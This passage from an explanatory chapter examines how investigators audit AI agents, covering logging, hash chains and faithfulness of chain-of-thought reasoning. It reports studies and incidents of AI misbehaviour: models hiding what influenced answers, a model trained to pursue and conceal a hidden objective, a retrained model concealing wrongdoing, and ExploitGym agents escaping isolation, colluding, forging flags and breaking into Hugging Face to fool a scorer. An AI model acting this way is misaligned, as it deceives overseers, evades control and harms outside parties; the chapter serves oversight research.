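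In the housing case, a record of smaller goals might show "reduce overpayments" becoming "find households whose average income is above 2,100". This would show that the mistake was made before any calculation. A rejected plan could matter just as much. If the record showed that the agent had considered asking a caseworker about the third month and dropped the idea to save time, the office could hardly claim that nobody had noticed a problem. The influence of information is harder to log. Software can record that the agent opened a payslip, and the chain of thought may mention the figure on it, but neither proves that the figure affected the decision, so an investigator would still need a rerun.

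### Whether a record can settle the question

Even a very long log can omit an essential fact. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five questions an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

To reconstruct what happened, an auditor needs a record of each action and its context, including failed attempts and approvals. If the log records that the housing agent queried the income database, but not what it asked for or what came back, an auditor knows that the query took place but can't reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues imagine a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contained only the final email, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had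 corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

A record can show that an action complied with the policy, show that it violated the policy, or leave the question undecided. Suppose the housing agent logs only the tenant's average income, 2,123. The tenant's actual incomes of 2,150, 2,240 and 1,980 give that average, but so would 2,110, 2,120 and 2,140. The subsidy rule forbids cancellation in the first case and requires it in the second. Nobody could tell from the log which case applied, however many other events it recorded. Whoever designs the log therefore needs to start with the rule and check that the log records every fact the rule depends on.

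This works for what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a program can check mechanically, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. Their framework doesn't cover policies that require judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. A complete log would still help a person judge such a case.

Responsibility becomes hard to trace when agents delegate. One agent may pass a task to another, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. A log that records only the last call shows which software acted but not where the task came from.

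Nian and colleagues grade how well a record resists tampering on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can alter entries undetected. At level 1, users can add entries but cannot delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 links the entries with hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider confirm who issued them.

Nian and colleagues' framework is still a proposal. They have not used it for a complete audit of a deployed agent, and they have no evidence of how complete a log must be in practice. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, most of them in tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. These problems suggest auditors would have trouble trusting the projects' records, but the researchers did not assess the records themselves.

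### A tamper-evident log for the housing agent

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and changing the text almost always changes the hash. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand, so the housing agent example uses a toy version that adds up all the numbers in an entry, including the previous entry's hash, and keeps the last three digits.

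| Entry | Contents | Hash carried from the entry before | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read incomes of 2150, 2240 and 1980 | 000 | 370 |
| 2 | Average of 2123 is above the limit of 2100 | 370 | 593 |
| 3 | Cancelled the subsidy in case 4312 | 593 | 905 |

The incomes add up to 6,370, so the hash of entry 1 is 370. For entry 2, the sum of 2,123, 2,100 and 370 is 4,593, so the hash is 593. For entry 3, the sum of 4,312 and 593 is 4,905, so the hash is 905.

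When the tenant complains, somebody at the office decides that a late payslip would sound better than an average and rewrites entry 2 as "Payslip due on day 5, received on day 9". The numbers are now 5, 9 and 370, so its hash is 384. But entry 3 still carries the old hash, 593. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch and know that somebody has changed the log.

With the toy function, the forger could hide the change by adding a meaningless reference number, 209, which would bring the hash back to 593. A good hash function prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

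The forger can also replace the 593 in entry 3 with 384, which changes the hash of entry 3 from 905 to 696. The whole chain is consistent again, and an investigator who receives only this version will find nothing wrong with it. This works however good the hash function is, and signatures don't help if the forger has the office's signing key.

An outsider can close this gap. Suppose that on the day of the cancellation, the office had sent the latest hash, 905, to the city's auditors. The rebuilt chain ends in 696, so the auditors would know that it was not the original. The office would not have to send them any of the tenant's data. It would have to send the hash promptly, though, because the auditors can't detect changes made before they received it.

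Even then, the chain cannot show that an entry was true when the agent's software wrote it. If the software had misread the third payslip and logged 1,980 instead of 2,980, the chain would preserve the error. The software might also log "all three months above the limit" when it had actually used the average.

The chain also cannot show that the log is complete. Suppose the agent looked up the tenant's nationality before it cancelled the subsidy, and the lookup was not logged. The three entries would still match their hashes, and the auditors would still hold 905. Outsiders could discover the lookup only from a record that the agent's software did not write, such as the population registry's own list of queries.

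### Who writes the record

Most agents have no such second record. The harness, the software that runs the model and passes its requests to tools, normally writes the log too. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks in use and found that only the harness wrote the log in every one.

The same paper tested what readers can learn from such records. Five harnesses ran fourteen tasks, and AI models from three vendors and a panel of people answered questions about the records. Readers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but none noticed more than half of the alterations the researchers had made. The two readers best at identifying faults could not tell what a harness had left out. A record that is very useful to an engineer who trusts it can therefore be much less useful to a tribunal that has reason to doubt it.

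The researchers then had the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agents ran, keep its own record of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records shows what the harness left out and what it added. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) cites a result from this work in which the researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of them, while the sandbox's record flagged all 28. The chain missed them because it protects entries only after the harness has written them.

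Zhao and colleagues propose that organisations decide who writes which records before anyone examines the evidence. A claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict, and if investigators can obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these details. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

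An invented firm in the chapter claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. Zhao and colleagues narrow the claim to emails with attachments sent in March. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each of these in advance, in a permission that names the recipient and identifies the file. The agent logs its actions, and a separate authorisation server logs the permissions. Every outgoing email has to pass through the mail gateway, which logs what it delivers.

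One email complied with the policy, since it appears in all three records with the same recipient and file, and somebody approved it before the agent sent it. For another email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email broke the policy, and the claim about March is false. The click shows only that somebody using that account confirmed something in the agent's own interface.

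Another email also has no permission on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its data. Zhao and colleagues treat the email as undecidable because the permission might have been in the lost log. This is fair to the firm, but it could reward firms for losing records. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by having auditors report the loss as a separate failure. A forum could go further and hold missing records against whoever had a duty to keep them.

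The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and every hash is correct, but it lists three emails with attachments while the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may be missing it, or a person may have used the same account. To find out which, the firm would need another record, such as one identifying the program that sent the email.

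A claim like the firm's is much easier to refute than to support. A single unapproved email refutes it. To support it, the firm has to rule out unapproved emails that nobody recorded, which the agent's log can't do. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sends only approved emails, and in the other, it also sends an unapproved one and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict each time, and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

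The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and outside the control of the people under audit. In the chapter's example, other teams in the same firm run the server and the gateway. This may satisfy the firm's managers, but a client suing the firm would have less reason to trust it. The housing office has a similar problem if its own staff run both the agent and the payment system. The tenant's bank would be a better second writer, because the office can't alter the bank's records, which show whether the payments stopped. But the bank can't confirm why they stopped, so the auditors would still need the agent's log.

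Zhao and colleagues invented the firm's records to teach the method and have not tested it on a real agent. Even if every record were intact, the method would not show whether the person who approved an email had read it.

Records other than logs can sometimes help. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor with the key can work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed every label that identified the agents, it could still attribute 21 to 25 per cent to individual agents, compared with less than 5 per cent for the other methods they tried. The method can help establish which agent wrote something, but it can't replace a lost record of a permission or show why an agent acted.

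### What recording costs

Logging need not slow agents down much, though developers sometimes worry that it will. Nian and colleagues measured the delay with Aegis, their own group's program, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against policies and produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Language models typically take between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice. Someone outside the group should repeat the measurement, but even a delay ten times as long would be a weak reason not to keep records. The figures do not include any delay from keeping a second, independent record.

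The storage needed depends on what the system records. The housing agent's three entries would fit in a few hundred bytes, although the complete documents and chain of thought behind them would need much more. A camera frame in the draft black-box standard's example takes 307,200 bytes, so one frame every ten seconds would come to about 2.7 gigabytes a day for each camera. A small robot could not keep that for long, which is why the recorder overwrites old data. A robot could store less by keeping images only from the minutes around a collision or a user's command to stop, but it would then lose the images of any accident its sensors failed to detect.

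The loss of privacy is the more serious drawback. A care robot's recorder could hold images and conversations from somebody's bedroom, and the housing agent's log would hold payslips. Winfield and colleagues' imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner avoids the problem by logging no personal data, which is possible because cleaning a floor doesn't require any. The housing agent can't do this because its decision depended on the tenant's income.

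Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting or encrypting sensitive data, and storing hashes in place of some content. They say they have not established which of these would leave enough detail for an audit. Hashes seem promising when someone else has the original. If the office deleted a payslip but kept its hash, the tenant could produce their own copy, and a matching hash would show that the agent had read the same file. If the tenant had lost it too, the hash would be useless. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting access to the second record and including only the fields needed for the verdict.

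Organisations also have to decide how long to keep the complete logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases. They recommend that developers set a default retention period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and keep logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making financial decisions.

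Keeping records for thirty days would be too short for many tenants. If a tenant has three months to appeal, the office needs to keep the income figures, the version of the rule and the agent's calculation for at least that long, and until the end of any appeal. It can't rely on its AI supplier to keep them, because the supplier may delete its copy before the tenant has found an adviser.

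## Can outsiders rely on what a system says about its own reasons?

If the city's auditors asked the housing agent why it had cancelled a subsidy, it would give reasons. Those reasons are faithful if they match what produced the decision. Whether the auditors should believe them depends largely on how engineers built the agent. Some agents store their goals and plans in a form that other software can look up and report. An agent built on a language model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, and they may have little to do with the decision.

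### Agents with explicit goals and plans

One long-established design is the belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are the information, possibly incomplete or wrong, that it holds about its surroundings. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers also give it plans, each with conditions for when to use it. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) have such an agent make the high-level choices for a satellite or a car, while an ordinary control system makes the continuous adjustments. They see this as useful for reports on accidents and near misses, because the reports can include the information the agent had and the goal it was pursuing.

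*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can get coffee in three ways. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be there. Shop coffee is good but expensive. In the example, Ann is out, but a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. Somebody then asks why it fetched its own card.

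To answer, a program starts from that action, works upwards through the agent's tree of goals, and collects six factors:

| Factor in the answer | Why the program includes it |
|---|---|
| The goal was to get kitchen coffee | This goal sits above the action in the tree |
| The agent had its own card | Fetching that card depends on it |
| A staff card was available | Kitchen coffee depends on it |
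| Ann was not in her office | This ruled out office coffee |
| The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's | A colleague's card was available, and the agent did not take it |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The agent had money, and did not go to the shop |

The program reads the first four factors from the goals and conditions that guided the agent, so they are faithful if the record of the agent's reasoning is accurate. The two preferences are weaker because the program infers them from an available option that the agent did not take, so the questioner learns little more than what the agent chose. Designers can improve on this by recording how each option affects the things the agent is meant to value, such as cost.

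People often want to know why a system did one thing instead of another. To explain why an agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, Winikoff's program leaves out everything the two options have in common and gives only two factors, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred that card. In a study with human participants, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred these shorter answers and trusted the system more when they got them. But explanations had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full one was worse than none. Even a faithful answer can inform people poorly, and their trust in an answer doesn't show that it is faithful.

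In *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos propose a stricter test. An answer is valid if it follows from the trace, the record of the agent's reasoning over an agreed period, but would no longer follow if the reasons offered with it were deleted. The trace has to include options the agent rejected and plans that failed.

This test would expose the wrong reason in the housing office's letter about the late payslip. If the payslip's date is deleted from the trace, the cancellation still follows from the average, so the date was not the reason. The test is worse at detecting padding, because an answer can pass if it includes one reason that matters among several that don't.

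A questioner and an agent sometimes work from different assumptions. Dennis and Oren (2022) designed a dialogue that finds where they differ, which may be in the plans, the plans' priorities, or the information the agent started with. A tribunal that expected the housing agent to check the tenant's income each month could use this dialogue to discover that it agreed with the agent about the income but disagreed about the plan for assessing it.

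A faithful reason can still be mistaken. If the coffee agent's information about Ann was out of date, "Ann was not in her office" would correctly report what the agent believed but be false. Dennis and colleagues accept a similar limit when they check agents before use. Their software goes through the possible combinations of inputs to confirm that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. This guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, and their results also depend on whether its beliefs are true.

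### Planting a cue

A language model has no list of goals that a program can read back in this way. Its chain of thought and any later explanation are both output from the model. Researchers therefore test whether the text leaves out something they know affected the answer.

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If it argues for C only from the subject matter, it is unfaithful, even if the argument is sensible.

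*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews how this research developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts, including ones that attributed an answer to an authority, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been corrupted, the answer did not depend much on that text. This dependence varied considerably from task to task.

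Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an investigator should not take detail as a sign of candour. In another study that used logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

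Young then tested 12 models whose developers had published the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate depended heavily on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
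|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the target answer to the first position. It rarely changed anything, and a search for words can't show whether a model noticed the new order.

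Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. An investigator would therefore need results for the model that made the decision, preferably from tests of the kind of influence that might have affected that decision.

Even then, the percentage depends on how it is measured. The 69.7 per cent comes from one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave 82.6 per cent. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. The word search gave full credit to reasoning that mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. Young compared the automated judges with each other but did not have people label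 a sample, so it is hard to tell which was more accurate.

The wording of the hints also seems to matter. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test, compared with 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints, but also to looser judging and possible updates to the model. These figures are good evidence that models often omit what influenced them, but a poor guide to how often a particular system will do so in use.

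A rougher, keyword-based count found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, which seems too strong, since the question had only told them to select an answer. Whatever the cause, anyone who received only the answer would have missed most of the evidence. An office that keeps its decision letters but discards the reasoning therefore loses the more informative record.

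### Cues that arrive through tools

The housing agent would get most of its information from databases, emails and scanned payslips, not from a hint in a user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

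Gema and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, and did not count a passing mention of those views. If 50 of 100 answers take the user's side, and the reasoning records a decision to do so in 20 of those 50, the rate of recorded decisions is 20/50, or 0.4. The share of all answers with unrecorded tailoring is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

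All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the user's views. The rate of unrecorded tailoring was between 0.03 and 0.21 higher for tool results than for user messages. The models could generally understand the material. When 11 of them were asked only to identify which side it favoured, each got more than 80 per cent right.

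Some answers would have matched the user's views by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue. Coincidence may still account for part of the difference. Answers agreed with the user 58 per cent of the time when the message stated the preference outright, but 43 per cent when the model had to infer it from a tool result. If models paid less attention to the tool results, more of the agreement there would have been coincidental.

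The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and rate how far each answer was tailored to the user. Its ratings scored 0.71 to 0.73 across the four conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained about 0.02 in every condition. These gains are much smaller than one might expect from a text that supposedly sets out the model's reasons.

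### Getting models to disclose more

Telling models to give their sources did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer, the gap between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring to user messages increased, which is not an improvement. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help either. Having them reason for longer reduced unrecorded tailoring in OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, but had little or no effect on two others.

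Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead used steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs to push its output in some direction. They steered three fairly small models towards acknowledging hints. The models used the hints about as often as before but hid this less often. This is encouraging because increasing disclosure by making models pay more attention to hints would have made their decisions worse.

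A developer could use such methods to get better records of future decisions, but the methods can't recover the reasons for a past one. An investigator who steers the model and reruns the tenant's file gets an account only of the rerun. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that chains of thought had become less reliable for monitoring in its GPT-6 Astra model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease".

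### Unfaithful reasons as evidence

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can use a model's stated reasons even if those reasons don't reflect how it produced its output. The paper relies on Bovens's account of accountability, in which a forum judges the explanation someone offers because it cannot observe that person's thinking. It proposes treating the model as a "proxy actor" for auditors' convenience, without implying that the model is responsible for anything. On this view, a reason made up afterwards still shows which norms the model invokes, and auditors can look for the source of those norms in its training data and instructions.

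To test this, the researchers took rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday moral judgements that draws on Reddit, and had another model write self-interested opposites. They then fine-tuned three models, training them further on a small amount of material. One version of each model was trained on the original rules and another on the opposites. All the versions faced 100 dilemmas about whether to reveal or conceal something, such as executives' interference in a decision.

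Two researchers sorted a sample of the reasons by type, without knowing which version had produced them. The sample contained only 20 responses for each condition. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.2-11B cited safety rules or policies in 40 per cent of cases and moral principles in another 40 per cent. After training on the opposites, it gave self-interested reasons in 85 per cent (17 responses). In the dilemma about the executives, the original model revealed the interference for the sake of transparency, while the retrained one, to avoid "reputational damage", reported that the investigation had found no issues.

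The effect was weaker in other models. About 65 per cent of the retrained Pixtral-12B's reasons were self-interested, but many of its responses were incoherent. About 70 per cent of Qwen-3.5-9B's reasons were still moral.

Instructions mattered as much as training. When the researchers told LLaMA to follow honesty and fairness, every version cited moral principles in all the sampled responses, including the version trained on their opposites. When they gave it contrary instructions, even the original model produced self-interested reasons in 85 per cent of cases. This supports their claim that reasons reflect what people put into a system. It also means an operator could get respectable reasons by adding a line of instructions, so auditors need to test the system with the instructions it had when it acted.

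The experiment can't show that the stated reasons produced the choices. The self-interested training texts contained self-interested rules, and a model could learn to repeat those rules even if they didn't affect its choices. These texts were also much longer than the originals, and a single model wrote them, so part of the change may be in style. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the problem of style and also that the stated reasons may not describe the model's internal processes.

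A bad decision can also come with a well-constructed defence. In a larger test, an AI judge rated 63.4 per cent of the retrained LLaMA's responses as contrary to the reference norm but internally consistent. The model sometimes justified concealment as setting clear boundaries, which sounds like a safety principle. A forum that checked only whether an account was internally consistent would accept many of these responses.

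Bovens does not ask forums to judge that way. He also lets them question the account-giver, partly to find out whether the account is true.

People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too, often without any dishonesty. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Courts deal with such witnesses by checking what they say against documents and other testimony. Investigators can rerun software with one thing changed, but courts can't do this with a witness, who would remember the first choice.

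The argument in *Follow the Norm* works best when auditors compare many decisions. Suppose the housing office fine-tunes its agent on old case notes, and the auditors run the same 200 test files through the versions from before and after. The earlier version cites the rule about each month's income in 180 files, while the later one cites it in 90 and mentions saving money in the rest. The auditors can conclude that the update changed which norms the agent invokes, even if they can't vouch for any of its reasons. They would then want to see the case notes and check whether the decisions also changed. They could compare agents from two suppliers in the same way.

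The tenant needs to know what caused one decision, and the agent's stated reasons can't establish that. If they mention an improper factor, such as the tenant's nationality, investigators have a good lead and the office has something to explain, although a model can also mention a fact that made no difference. If they don't mention nationality, that is weak evidence that it played no part. In Young's tests, when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint about three times in ten. To find out whether nationality affected the cancellation, investigators would still need to rerun the decision with a different nationality, several times if the agent's output varies.

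## How have investigators worked out what a system was trying to do?

Investigators rarely have only a system's stated reasons as evidence of what it was trying to do. They can also look at what it did, what information it had at the time and how its developers built it. Sometimes they can run it again and observe how it behaves. The objective they arrive at is the inferred goal, which may differ from the assigned goal.

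A single action rarely reveals a system's goal. If the housing agent cancels a subsidy, it may be reducing overpayments or closing files as quickly as it can. An investigator would look for files where these goals lead to different decisions. An agent whose only goal was to close files quickly would sometimes approve a household that the rule cuts off, because approving takes less work. If the agent never does this, that goal becomes less likely. An inferred goal is a hypothesis about behaviour, and it doesn't assume that software wants things the way a person does.

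The work is easiest when programmers have labelled the system's internal states with words that people can read.

### What the car took the pedestrian for

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Twenty months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

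Nobody had to infer the car's overall goal, because Uber had given it a test route and it was following it. The investigators needed to know what the software had taken Herzberg for. It sorted each object into a class and used the class to predict where the object would go, and it logged both. The board's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her |
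|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, not moving |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, on a collision course |

Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steadily crossing the road. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the case, reports that with 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary obstacle. It dropped that plan moments later, when it classified her as a moving bicycle. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow gently and alerted the driver about a fifth of a second before it hit her.

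The log showed that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so the sensors had not missed her. According to the NTSB's findings, as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, the software never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so it had not recognised a pedestrian and driven on.

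The log could not show why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The investigators had to learn how Uber had designed the software, and found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber then told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This supports the view that misclassification was the decisive fault. But the claim is Uber's own, and Uber had changed a great deal in the meantime, so the result can't show which change would have saved her.

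The person in the driver's seat was watching a video on a mobile device. Without the log, the driver could easily have taken all the blame, as the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described. Fortune also reported that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit had no standalone safety division. The car's misclassification explains why it did not stop, but only people could be held responsible for putting a car with those limits on a public road with one person watching it.

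Investigators could rely on the logged classes because the software used them to predict her path, and the "bicycle" classification contributed to the crash.

### Testimony and recorder data together

A recorder can't capture what the people around a machine were trying to do. To examine how investigators might fill that gap, Winfield and colleagues staged an accident in 2024 involving an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports or strengthens the wearer's movements. Volunteers investigated the accident by combining testimony with data from the recorder.

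An exoskeleton is a good test case because the wearer and the machine move the same limbs. An investigator may see from the data that a motor bent the knee, but can't tell from that whether the wearer was trying to sit down. The wearer can say, but may not know what command the motor received. Where the wearer's account conflicts with the data, the investigator at least knows which moment to examine.

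The exercise shows that people can practise such an investigation before anyone is hurt, but it is weaker evidence of how a real one would go. Witnesses to a staged accident don't have jobs or compensation at stake, so they have less reason to distort their accounts than, say, the housing office that discovered a late payslip.

### A goal planted in a language model

A language model may have no readable label for its goal. It is also hard to check whether an investigator has inferred the right goal, because in a real incident nobody knows the answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, dealt with this second problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by training a goal into a model and asking other researchers to find it.

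The planted goal was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models had odd preferences, such as rating recipes more highly if they contained chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit some of the preferences and to avoid admitting its objective. The model also exploited preferences it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

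An investigator who saw chocolate in an unsuitable recipe might conclude that the model was bad at writing recipes. After seeing several such oddities, the investigator might record each as a separate fault. Only the hypothesis that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models explains them all and predicts new ones.

Four teams looked for the goal without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model to behave in revealing ways, and examining patterns in its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the goal.

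This is some of the best evidence that access matters, although four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The task was also easier than a real inquiry, because the teams knew that somebody had hidden something and the training data contained documents describing the preferences the model exploited. The developer of an ordinary model doesn't usually leave investigators a description of its eventual goal.

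### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, many of them escaped this isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

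OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done and why. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

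The assigned goal was clear. Under the instructions, each agent had to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it got the flag any other way. No instruction mentioned Hugging Face. The agents might have been stealing answers, collecting access for its own sake, obeying each other, or doing something else, and these possibilities require different remedies.

Wijk and colleagues began with the order of events. ExploitGym's developers estimate that, by mistake, 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked successfully through the specified flaw. On 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks found that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents shared, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which let them produce the right flag for any task.

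These agents carried on after getting their flags, although an agent that wanted only the flag could have stopped there. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts, the full records of their runs, and fail any agent that had got its flag improperly. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag this way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

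So the agents set out to make a cheat look legitimate, and for that they needed to know how the scorer worked. Some of them reasoned that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could contain clues. As in Tempe, what the system did makes sense only once one knows what it had got wrong. (To say that an agent "believed" something here means that it wrote as much in its chain of thought and acted accordingly.)

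### What the investigators had to work with

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had planned only the first, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought and a copy of the message board, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

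On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much relevant material was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI looked harder and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

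OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it selected them with a simple search for any agent that had accessed the board during the period. The investigators repeated their test on another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity. Some of the rest was missing because an agent's computing environment had restarted, and some because transcripts had been cut off early.

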